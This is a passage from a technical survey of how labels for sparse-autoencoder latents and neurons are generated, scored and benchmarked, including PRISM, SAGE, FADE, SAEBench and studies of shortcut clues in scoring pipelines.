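If a latent responds to several unrelated things, one label has to leave some of them out or become so vague that it covers everything. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, write several labels instead. Their method, PRISM, has three steps:

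1. It takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of the latent's range, spread evenly so that the very strongest don't dominate.
2. It converts each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning and groups the vectors into five clusters.
3. It shows the 20 strongest excerpts of each cluster to a language model, which writes one label per cluster.

PRISM treats the latent as responding to one thing if the five labels have similar meanings, and as polysemantic if they differ. The method also works for neurons, and the paper's main illustration is a neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had marked as possibly responding to a single concept. PRISM's labels for that neuron included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

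Kopf and colleagues tested whether the labels reflected real patterns by generating texts from each label and measuring how well the neuron's activation separated them from ordinary text, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. The best of each neuron's five labels averaged 0.85. When the researchers swapped labels between neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65, because one of five labels will often score fairly well by luck. The average across all five labels was 0.65 when they were correctly assigned and 0.52 when they were swapped. Typical PRISM labels therefore contain some information, but much less than the best-of-five score suggests.

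Another problem is that PRISM always produces five clusters and forms them by comparing whole excerpts of up to 512 tokens. The clusters may therefore reflect differences in the subject of the surrounding text rather than in what the latent responds to. The "therefore" latent, for example, could get separate labels for subjects such as algebra, geometry and court judgments, and look polysemantic even though it responds to the same word in all of them.

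### Testing a label before accepting it

The methods described so far write a label from fixed evidence. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the label as a hypothesis and gathers new evidence to test it, using several agents that all run on GPT-5. The agents write four hypotheses about what a latent responds to, based on its ten strongest examples. For each hypothesis, they write a text that should activate the latent if the hypothesis is right, run the studied model on it and measure the activation. Depending on the result, they accept, reject or refine the hypothesis, or try another text. The final label combines all the accepted hypotheses, so the label of a polysemantic latent can include more than one.

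Neuronpedia labelled a latent from Qwen3-4B as detecting negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE's agents tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". In another case, they confirmed that a latent fires on code for locking shared data in several programming languages, but not on a sentence about locking a door.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on 120 latents, ten from each of four layers in three models. One measure was how reliably a language model could use the label to write text that activated the latent. SAGE scored higher in every layer, by 0.28 on average, and in one layer of GPT-OSS-20b it scored 0.67 against 0.12. On the other measure, predicting activations on text the agents had not seen, the average gain was only 0.07. The first measure favours SAGE because its agents select labels by writing activating texts,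 which is almost the same task. The gain of 0.07 is probably a better guide to how much the testing improves the labels.

SAGE can also fail if the agents choose the wrong tests. To check whether the "therefore" latent represents mathematical reasoning, they might write a proof that contains "therefore", see a strong activation and accept the hypothesis. They would also need to test a proof without the word to detect the mistake.

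In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use similarity to find sentences that are close to the activating ones but leave the latent inactive. These harder negative examples revealed biases in existing methods that random ones had not revealed. They also split each label into components and explore revisions as branches of a tree, and both changes improved the labels.

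Theory also gives a reason to expect latents like the "therefore" one. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified case in which reasoning comes with a stable verbal cue, and finds that the pressure towards sparsity can preserve the cue while suppressing the more varied content of the reasoning. If real dictionaries behave similarly, labels about reasoning need this kind of testing more than most other labels do.

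### Labelling from the direction alone

Repeated testing increases the computation needed for each label. *SAEVerbalizer* instead trains a language model to produce a label directly from a latent's decoder direction, with no example texts. While the model reads a fixed prompt asking for a description, the method adds the direction to the model's activation vectors at one layer, scaled to about a fifth of those vectors' usual length. The layers above it then generate the label.

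Before training on labelled latents, Gemma 3 27B produced a label that agreed with Neuronpedia's for only 1 to 3% of latents, according to a language model acting as judge. Training on 1,500 labelled latents raised agreement to 36% on the main test set, and training on 48,000 raised it to 52.3%. Agreement reached 56.1% on a set with stricter quality standards and 80.5% on 200 latents from the start of the dictionary, which the dictionary's training method prioritises. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, never exceeded 20% on the main set.

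The trained model can also label latents in other dictionaries. Without further training, its labels for a smaller dictionary on the same layer agreed with Neuronpedia's on 64.4% of the main test set. This could save a lot of work, because the usual process searches the corpus again for every dictionary.

These percentages apply only to latents with fairly clear meanings, because the test sets exclude those whose Neuronpedia labels failed a quality filter. Agreement with the reference labels doesn't make a new label correct, because the reference labels also came from top-activating examples. Where the two labels disagree, the new one is sometimes better. Neuronpedia describes one latent as responding to "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model wrote "forever", which was the most strongly activating word in every example. The paper's examples of this are hand-picked, so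 they don't show how often the new label is better.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe a whole activation vector instead of a single latent. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the model together, one to describe the vector and one to rebuild it from the description, and rewarded descriptions that made the rebuilt vector more accurate. The rebuilt vectors captured 60 to 80% of the variance. The descriptions usually get the general theme right but sometimes include false details, such as a king the original text never mentioned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that a description can identify a vector without explaining what it does. Suppose a description says that a vector occurs on words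 like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about "sorry" may be enough to rebuild the vector, so the claim about the model's decision could be false without making the rebuilt vector less accurate. In a causal test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and shifted the model's vector accordingly, and the model changed its planned rhyme about half the time. This shows that the description had picked out something that influences the rhyme, but claims about what a model believes or intends would each need a separate test.

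## How is a label scored, and which benchmarks exist?

Researchers score a label by testing how well it can be used to predict which further texts will activate the latent. Usually another language model, the scorer, makes these predictions from the label and the test texts, without being shown where the latent fired. Scoring methods differ in what the scorer has to predict, and a label can do well on one method and fail on another.

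### Detection, with a worked example

In detection, the scorer decides for each passage whether the latent fires anywhere in it. Paulo and colleagues show the scorer five shuffled passages at a time and ask for a list of ones and zeros. They test each label on 100 activating passages and 100 on which the latent stays at zero.

Suppose a smaller test of the invented "therefore" latent uses 20 activating passages and 20 negative examples. The activating passages all contain "therefore" and consist of 12 proofs, 7 other mathematical texts and 1 court judgment. The negatives are 8 mathematical texts without the word and 12 texts on other subjects. Given the label "mathematics", the scorer accepts 19 activating passages and 8 negatives. Given "the word 'therefore' in proofs", it accepts 12 activating passages and no negatives.

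Balanced accuracy averages the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts and the share of negatives that it rejects. If it accepts $TP$ of $P$ activating passages and rejects $TN$ of $N$ negatives, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

"Mathematics" gets ½(19/20 + 12/20) = 0.775, and the other label gets ½(12/20 + 20/20) = 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5.

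The difference between scores of 0.775 and 0.80 is a single passage, so it is no reason to prefer either label. The scores also don't show which label to narrow and which to broaden. "Mathematics" is too broad because it covers mathematical texts that don't contain "therefore", while "the word 'therefore' in proofs" is too narrow and misses eight activating passages.

Recall and precision do reveal this. Recall is the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts, and precision is the share of accepted passages that really activate the latent. "Mathematics" has a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 19/27, or 0.70. The narrower label has a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 1. A common way to combine them is the F1 score:

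$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This gives 0.81 for "mathematics" and 0.75 for the narrower label, which reverses their order.

The mix of passages matters even more than the formula. Real latents often fire in fewer than one passage in a thousand. Suppose the same 20 activating passages sit among 20,000 passages of ordinary text, which also include 100 mathematical texts without "therefore", and the scorer judges as before:

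| Test passages | Label | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 activating, 20 chosen negatives | mathematics | 0.775 | 0.81 |
| 20 activating, 20 chosen negatives | "therefore" in proofs | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 20 activating among 20,000 ordinary | mathematics | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| 20 activating among 20,000 ordinary | "therefore" in proofs | 0.80 | 0.75 |

In ordinary text, the label "mathematics" has an almost perfect balanced accuracy because the scorer correctly rejects 19,880 passages about other things. Yet only 19 of the 119 passages it accepts activate the latent, so a reader who expects the latent to fire on mathematics would usually be wrong.

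If the scorer gives a probability for each passage instead of a yes or no, researchers can use the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_+ = s_-)$$

An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. AUC doesn't require a cut-off between yes and no. With yes-or-no answers, it equals balanced accuracy, so it has the same weakness when the latent rarely fires.

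Detection scores from different studies aren't necessarily comparable. Van der Ben and colleagues use only the passages that activate a latent most strongly, so a label based on those passages can score well more easily than in Paulo and colleagues' test, which covers the whole range of activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade even a good detection score as only moderate evidence for a label, unless the negatives include near misses.

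### Scoring tokens, strengths and effects

Simulation, the method OpenAI used for GPT-2's neurons, asks the scorer for more detail. The scorer predicts an activation $p_t$ for every token $t$, and the score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the true activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(p_t - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})^2}}$$

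Here $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{p}$ are averages. Halving every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged, so the score measures how well the predictions identify the right tokens and their relative strengths. To save money, researchers usually test labels on a mix of random passages and those that activate the latent most strongly, which biases the score towards the latent's peak activations.

Fuzzing tests a label at the level of tokens and takes less compute than simulation. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether every marked token fits the label, so it doesn't have to find the tokens itself. For a latent that Paulo and colleagues labelled as responding to web links with query parameters, the fuzzing score was 0.97 and the simulation score was 0.19. The scorer could easily recognise a marked link but couldn't tell which parts of the link activated the latent.

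Embedding scoring uses a small text-embedding model, rather than a large language model, to turn the label and each passage into vectors. The similarity between the label and a passage serves as the prediction, and the score is the AUC of those similarities. Labels that share a subject with the passages score higher, so the method suits some latents better than others. One latent fired on the word "plus" in sentences about construction costs, baking and comics. Its label, about logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because the sentences had little in common with a description of conjunctions.

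A related method, surprisal scoring, measures how much better a language model predicts a passage when given the label than when given the uninformative label "Various unrelated sentences". A good label should improve prediction more on activating passages than on others, and the score is again an AUC.

The table compares the main methods. The costs are for scoring 100,000 labels with 100 passages each, using Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer for every method except embedding. The last column gives each method's rank correlation with people's ratings of 81 labels on a four-point scale from unrelated to fully descriptive.

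| Method | What it predicts | Score for guessing | Cost | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Activation on each token | 0 | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Which passages activate the latent | 0.5 | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether marked tokens are right | 0.5 | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Which passages activate the latent | 0.5 | $50 | 0.32 |

The lower price for simulation requires token probabilities, which providers of leading closed models don't offer. Fuzzing costs far less, and its scores agree best with human ratings. That agreement may partly reflect the rating task, because people rated how well a label described the marked tokens, which is close to what fuzzing measures.

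Across 800 labels, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores but only 0.44 with detection scores. Paulo and colleagues recommend using several scores because the disagreements between them are informative. One label, about verbs that connect a subject with further details in formal or descriptive writing, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It described the right sort of word but was too vague about the passages in which that word activates the latent.

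Purity reverses the roles of label and latent. In the version that Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use, a language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the label's concept. The researchers then rank the passages by the latent's activation and calculate the average precision:

$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

The value $p_j$ is the share of the first $j$ passages in the ranking that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all passages expressing the concept that appear among those first $j$. The sum is high if the passages that express the concept come before all others.

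Purity, measured by average precision, can reveal a problem that AUC misses. Suppose 10 passages out of 1,000 express the concept, and 10 unrelated passages activate the latent more strongly than any of them. The AUC is still 0.99, because the 10 relevant passages outrank the other 980, but the average precision is only 0.33. Low purity suggests that the latent responds to something the label leaves out, which often means that the latent is polysemantic.

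All these scores concern the texts that activate a latent. Intervention scoring concerns its effects on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues have the studied model continue a set of prompts normally and again with the latent forced on. The scorer then estimates how probable the label $z$ is, given each continuation:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{forced text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

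The score is positive if the forced text makes the label easier to guess. A strong enough push can make the model repeat the same few words whatever the prompt, which makes the effect trivial to describe. The researchers therefore compare latents only at equal strength, measured by how far the push shifts the model's next-token predictions.

Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. A label can thus correctly describe a latent's effect on the model's output without helping to predict when the latent activates, or the reverse. If forcing the "therefore" latent to activate made the model write proofs, the label "mathematical proofs" would score well on intervention even though it wrongly describes the texts that activate the latent.

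### Benchmarks for ordinary latents

Researchers have built several test suites around these methods so that results from different projects can be compared. The best known for sparse autoencoders is the suite that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe. It has eight tests, and its creators ran it on more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs. The labelling task works as follows:

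1. Run the studied model over 2 million tokens of text, in passages of 128 tokens, and pick 1,000 latents that are not dead.
2. For each latent, collect the strongest passages and some others, choosing stronger ones with higher probability. Mark the active tokens.
3. Have GPT-4o mini write a label from these passages.
4. Shuffle together 14 test passages: ten random ones, two of the strongest and two chosen with probability proportional to activation.
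5. Have a language model read the label and pick out the passages that should activate the latent.
6. Record the share of the 14 passages that it classified correctly.

The task uses plain accuracy, so a judge that rejects every passage scores 10/14, or 0.71, if none of the random passages activates the latent. Each mistake lowers the score by 0.07, so a single latent's score is very coarse. The average over 1,000 latents is steadier, though a new random draw of texts would still shift it a little.

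Labelling scores generally rose as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, but most designs got worse with size on other tests in the suite, which measure how cleanly a dictionary separates concepts. One of these tests looks for absorption, in which a latent for a general property stops firing on some cases because more specific latents fire instead. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that fires on 95% of such words but misses an arbitrary 5%. The label "words starting with S" could still get full marks in the labelling test, which uses only four activating passages, all taken from places where the latent fires.

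Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, score dictionaries without using labels or a language model as judge. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of stories on 1,000 subjects, each pair presenting its subject in opposite ways. In one pair, the first story describes a hugely powerful computer and the second a device that can't add two numbers. For each dictionary, they average every latent's activation over each story. The final score adds the largest difference in any latent between the two stories to the largest departure of any latent from its average over all pairs, then subtracts a penalty based on sparsity.

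CE-Bench scores a whole dictionary, so it can't show whether any particular label is right. Its main result is a rank correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's labelling scores. Without the sparsity penalty, the correlation was 0.55. Gulko and colleagues chose the size of the penalty to maximise agreement with SAEBench, apparently on the same 48 dictionaries, so the correlation could well be lower on new ones. Larger dictionaries also scored higher on CE-Bench, but the score depends on the most responsive latent, and the maximum of 65,000 values tends to exceed the maximum of 4,000 even if the latents are no better.

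FADE is more useful for finding out what is wrong with a label. Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 neurons or latents from a single layer of each model, with GPT-4o mini as the evaluator. Besides purity, FADE has three other measures:

- **Clarity.** The evaluator writes texts from the label, and the measure compares the latent's activations on them with its activations on random natural text. It equals |2 × AUC − 1|, so guessing gives 0.
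- **Responsiveness.** This applies the same formula to natural passages that the evaluator has rated for the concept.
- **Faithfulness.** The model writes text with the latent forced to various strengths. If the concept appears in a share $R_0$ of the texts with the latent at zero, and in at most a share $R_{\max}$ with the latent changed, faithfulness is $(R_{\max} - R_0)/(1 - R_0)$, or zero if there is no increase.

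The pattern of scores can suggest what is wrong with a label. One latent fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Texts written from that label didn't activate the latent, so clarity was low. Natural passages that matched the label did activate it, so responsiveness and purity were high. Another latent's label correctly named its main concept, but low purity showed that the latent also responded to other things. In a third case, low responsiveness and low purity showed that the label was too broad.

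Puri and colleagues also compared FADE with simulation on neurons from Llama 3.1 8B. Many neurons with high-scoring labels under simulation had low purity, and the top tenth by simulation score had lower purity than the sample as a whole. Choosing the labels with the best simulation scores would therefore have favoured neurons that also respond to things outside their labels.

FADE's results for dictionary size conflict with SAEBench's. When Puri and colleagues moved from a Gemma 2 dictionary of 16,000 latents to one of 65,000, average clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 and purity from 0.69 to 0.66. Neuronpedia's labels showed the same decline. The dictionaries came from different layers and training runs, but differences between the tests probably explain much of the conflict. Latents in larger dictionaries tend to be more specific. A vague label is enough to distinguish a specific latent's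 passages from random text, which is SAEBench's test, but not to write a new text that activates the latent. The drop in clarity is therefore more relevant to a taxonomy with fine distinctions.

FADE's evaluator rates each passage as not expressing, partly expressing or clearly expressing the concept. The calculation then discards the middle group, which is a weakness because a label's boundaries matter most for those passages. They are also the hardest to rate. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o's rating on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o put in the lowest group but on only 45% of those in the middle group.

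### Tests with a known right answer

SAEBench, CE-Bench and FADE all use latents whose true meaning is unknown, so they can show that one label predicts better than another but not whether either is correct. In their survey, Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high simulation score might reflect the scorer's skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the label. They call for a benchmark of model components with agreed "gold" descriptions.

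FIND, a benchmark from 2023, tests explainers on functions built to resemble components of trained networks. Some functions operate on numbers and others on text, and each comes with a correct description. The explainer chooses inputs, observes the outputs and writes its own description, which is compared with the correct one. Language-model agents often worked out a function's overall behaviour but missed local details, such as a small range of inputs on which it behaved differently. Known answers make FIND a clean test of an explainer's ability, but success on these functions doesn't guarantee success on latents, which may have no simple description.

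*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) scores labels for neurons in image models. An image generator turns the label into pictures, and the score compares the neuron's activations on these pictures with its activations on a control set of natural images. One of the two measures is AUC, which *LINE* (2026), a newer labelling method for image models, describes as the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more strongly than a random control image does. The other is the difference between the mean activations on the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the control images.

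Each neuron in an image model's output layer has a known correct label, because it stands for a class such as "coffee mug", while neurons inside the model do not. Kopf and colleagues used these known labels to check the method on four models. For ResNet18, the true class names had an average AUC of 0.98 and random ones 0.47. They then compared existing labelling methods and found that quality varied widely, and that labels for lower layers were generally less accurate. To use this method for sparse latents, researchers would have to adjust the AUC formula, because it gives no credit for ties. A latent that stays at zero on both generated and control texts would otherwise score worse than chance.

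Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) test the scoring formulas themselves in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They show that 19 existing evaluation methods all compare a unit's activations on a set of inputs with the presence of the label's concept in those inputs. This let them compare 18 metrics on the same data.

The motivating example is a neuron that fires on dogs and cats, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", so it doesn't reveal when a label is too broad. Precision doesn't reveal when a label is too narrow, because it is perfect for "dog" and "cat" as well as "pet". Only "pet" has a perfect intersection over union, which is the number of inputs where the neuron fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

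Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general checks. The Missing Labels Test takes the correct concept and randomly deletes half of the places where it is marked as present, which makes the concept too narrow. The Extra Labels Test marks it as present in places where it is absent, which makes it too broad. A reliable metric should give a clearly lower score in both cases. They ran the checks on vision and language models, including on final-layer neurons and linear probes, for which a correct concept is available.

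Only five of the 18 metrics passed both tests: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. CoSy's two measures, AUC and the difference in mean activations, failed, so neither is reliable on its own. The "therefore" example shows how this can happen. The label "mathematics" reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97 in ordinary text, although most of the passages it picked out were wrong.

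Simulation scores use Pearson correlation, which passed the checks by Oikarinen and colleagues but failed when they calculated it with the common shortcut of mixing top and random passages. Purity does better because it uses average precision, a standard estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve. However, the researchers treat the checks as a minimum requirement, and a metric that passes can still mislead if the test passages are badly chosen.

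### Scoring a latent without a label

A low score can mean that the label is bad or that the latent has no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2026) separate these possibilities in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* by testing latents without labels. They count a latent as interpretable if a person who has seen a few examples can tell activating passages from others, even if no one can put the pattern into words.

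Their main test shows five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the latent with similar strength, and the fifth is an intruder that activates other latents but not this one. The four passages have their active tokens marked, and the intruder has a similar number of random tokens marked. A person or model must pick out the intruder, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The authors took the test themselves on 105 latents from SmolLM2 135M, a very small model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

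Language models ranked the latents in much the same order. The table gives the correlation between each model's accuracy and the human accuracy over 56 latents:

| Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.80 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 |

Two people judged the same 40 latents, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87. Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs. These figures are rough because each person saw only three to five tests per latent, but they suggest that a strong model can stand in for a person, at least for ranking latents. Claude's scores were usually lower than the human ones.

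The test also shows how a latent's meaning changes with activation strength. Llama 70B could sometimes pick out the intruder even when all five passages activated the latent and the intruder did so at a different strength. It found a weak passage among four from the strongest tenth 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. If most latents responded to one thing that was either present or absent, the model would do no better than guessing. A label that ignores strength therefore leaves something out for many latents.

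For large dictionaries, Paulo and Belrose offer a version of the intruder test that needs less compute. It checks whether an embedding model places a latent's activating passages close together. Its scores correlated with human accuracy on the intruder test at 0.78 when they trained the embedding model to take account of the marks, and at 0.42 without that training. Fuzzing, which unlike this version needs a label, reached 0.77, and detection reached 0.48.

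Comparing a latent's intruder score with its label's score can show whether the problem is the latent or the label. If people or models easily find the intruder but the label scores badly on detection, the label needs rewriting. If both scores are low, a better label may not exist, and there is a case for leaving the latent out of a taxonomy. The intruder test can't help choose between labels, though. The "therefore" latent would pass easily whether its label was "therefore" or "mathematical reasoning", since the marked word is the same in four of the five passages.

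## Can a label score well without being right?

A label's score is evidence about the label only if the scorer needed the label to get that score. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested this with simple rules that ignore both the label and the words of the test passages. Chen applied them to fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, in which a scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit a label. A rule that only counts the marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models given the labels averaged 0.838 on the same items.

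### Clues in the test items

Chen's main sample consists of 500 random latents from a dictionary for GPT-2 small, with 1,001 stored runs. A run has 20 activating passages and 5 negative examples. Each activating passage is a window of 17 tokens, cut so that the strongest activation falls on the ninth token, in the middle. The software then marks the two kinds of passage differently:

- **Activating passages.** It marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest in the passage.
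- **Negative examples.** No token is active here, so it marks $n$ randomly drawn tokens. The number $n$ is the average count of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up.

That average includes weakly active tokens, which go unmarked in the activating passages because they fall below the threshold. Negatives therefore have more marks on average (3.6) than activating passages (1.9).

Suppose the invented "therefore" latent has an activation of 9 on "therefore" and 2 on each of the next two tokens in every activating passage. The threshold is 2.7, so only "therefore" gets a mark. But three tokens are active in each of these passages, so every negative gets three marks. Anyone who knows this can sort all the passages correctly by counting marks, with no label or with a wrong one such as "cake recipes". Chen found a real latent for which every activating passage has one mark and every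 negative has two.

The counting rule has an unfair advantage, because Chen gave it the value of $n$, which the language models didn't have. Chen also looked for rules that work without $n$. One accepts a passage if it has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run, and another accepts it if the marks form one unbroken span. Chen chose these rules after seeing the data, so they might have fitted that sample by luck. To check this, Chen registered a test in advance and ran the unchanged rules on 500 other latents, where they did almost as well.

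| Test items | Rule | Rule's score | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 500 latents | Count marks, given $n$ | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| | Ninth token marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| | Fewer marks than the run's maximum | 0.905 | 0.838 |
| | Marks form one span | 0.924 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2, 500 held-out latents | Fewer marks than the run's maximum | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| | Marks form one span | 0.913 | 0.844 |
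| Gemma 2 2B, 12 latents | Count marks, given $n$ | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| | Fewer marks than the run's maximum | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| | Marks form one span | 0.730 | 0.794 |

The ninth-token rule works because the middle token of an activating passage is nearly always active enough to get a mark. The software also resets its random number generator to the same seed each time, so it marks negatives at the same few positions, which happen to rarely include the middle one. With truly random positions, the rule would score 0.880. In simulation, predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives a correlation of 0.73 with the true activations.

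The Gemma evidence is much weaker because it comes from only 27 runs. The counting rule still wins clearly when it is given $n$. Without $n$, the "fewer marks" rule's lead could easily be chance, and the "one span" rule scores below the language models. The Gemma passages are 127 tokens long and the peak can be anywhere in them, so looking at the middle token is nearly useless and scores 0.552.

Other pipelines also contain clues that identify the right passages without the label. EleutherAI's current code always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in a non-activating passage, but only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there. On items that Chen built from this code, a rule that rejects any passage with a mark in that position scores 0.978. SAEBench's labelling task shows passages without marks, so rules like this can't be used on it.

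In the data OpenAI released with its neuron descriptions, each neuron's file lists the five passages that activate it most strongly before the random ones, so the order reveals which passages are which. Across 400 neurons, predicting 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations. GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions reached 0.160, and GPT-4 never saw the order, so it can't have used it. The comparison shows how much of a simulation score can come from knowing which passages activate a neuron, without knowing which tokens in them do.

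Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software. The rebuilt version reproduced the stored order of the items in all 2,030 runs, which makes a serious mistake unlikely.

### When a score is evidence about the label

Suppose a rule accepts a share $q_+$ of the activating passages and a share $q_-$ of the negatives. Its balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(q_+ + (1 - q_-)\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(q_+ - q_-)$$

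If the rule uses only the marks, and the marks follow the same pattern in both kinds of passage, the rule will on average accept both equally often, so $q_+ = q_-$ and it scores 0.5. Any score above 0.5 must come from a difference in how the two kinds of passage were marked. The rule doesn't use the label, so its score is the same whether the label is right, wrong or nonsense.

Let $S$ be the score of the best rule that ignores the label. If a language model scores $S$ or less, the same result was available with any label at all, so the number alone says nothing for this one. Scoring above $S$ isn't sufficient either. The model may have noticed something odd about the activating passages, or used a clue for which nobody has written a rule. To check, researchers can swap labels between latents and score again. The passages and marks stay the same, so whatever the model gained from them remains,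 and only the contribution of the correct label disappears. Chen accepts a score as evidence only if

$$\text{score}(\text{true label}) > S \quad \text{and} \quad \text{score}(\text{shuffled label}) \le S$$

The stored GPT-2 scores fail this test, because 0.838 is below 0.969. To find out whether any scorer could pass, Chen built new simulation items for 49 latents from 64-token windows cut at random positions. Predicting a peak in the middle of these windows gives a correlation of 0.003. Two models scored much higher with the true labels than with shuffled ones, so they clearly used the labels. Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of answers instead of writing text, scored 0.331 with the true labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019.

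Requiring a score above $S$ is strict, though. In the experiments by Paulo and colleagues, random labels scored little better than guessing and far below the real ones. A drop that large is good evidence that the labels mattered, regardless of what a counting rule would have scored on the same items. The comparison with $S$ is still useful for judging how high a score is, because a fuzzing score of 0.84 is less impressive when a rule that uses no information about the latent gets 0.97.

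A label can pass both conditions and still be wrong. Shuffling catches labels unrelated to their latents, but a label that is merely too broad, such as "mathematical reasoning" for the "therefore" latent, will still pass. A harder control would swap in the label of a closely related latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a similar test, the descriptive collision test, which checks whether one label also fits unrelated latents.

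### Do the clues change any conclusions?

The language models might not use the clues. Chen looked at activating passages in which the middle token has no mark. Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance rate for these passages was 24 percentage points lower than for other activating passages in the same run. This suggests that the position of the marks influenced it, unless those passages were harder to judge. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 4 points and could be due to chance. Neither model's judgements seemed to depend on the number of marks.

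Chen also rebuilt the GPT-2 items so that negatives had the same pattern of marks as activating passages. The scores of the counting and ninth-token rules fell to about 0.5, as the formula predicts. Llama's score changed by only 0.001, so it had not depended on those clues.

Using a criterion set in advance, Chen also concluded that the clues had not been shown to change how the latents rank. Jev's scores for the 49 latents on Neuronpedia's passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the new windows, and of 0.51 with the scores of the middle-token rule. However, the criterion may be insensitive. When Chen planted a position clue in some of the items, the scores rose but the ranking barely changed, so the experiment did not show whether the criterion would detect a real reordering.

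Chen could recheck only one published comparison between dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues had found that a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 latents scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing than one with 16,000. In Chen's rerun, removing the mark clues changed the gap between them by 0.004. But the larger dictionary had scored slightly lower even before the clues were removed, so the rerun neither confirms nor overturns the published ranking. Chen says the results do not show that published rankings are wrong.

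Someone building a taxonomy often needs absolute scores as well as a ranking, for instance to discard every label that scores below 0.8. Such a threshold has no fixed meaning if the score depends on how the passages were cut. Jev's average was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the new ones, and a follow-up experiment indicated that the gap was mainly due to passage length.

### Good scores on untrained models

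A label can also be right and still reveal nothing that the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and then on versions of the same models without their training:

- **Untrained.** The model with the weights it had before training began.
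- **Randomised.** The trained model with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix.
- **Randomised except for embeddings.** The same, but keeping the trained tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.
- **Noise control.** The trained model with a new random vector for every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word look unrelated.

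For each dictionary, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained, untrained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The trained version differed more clearly from the others in the smallest models.

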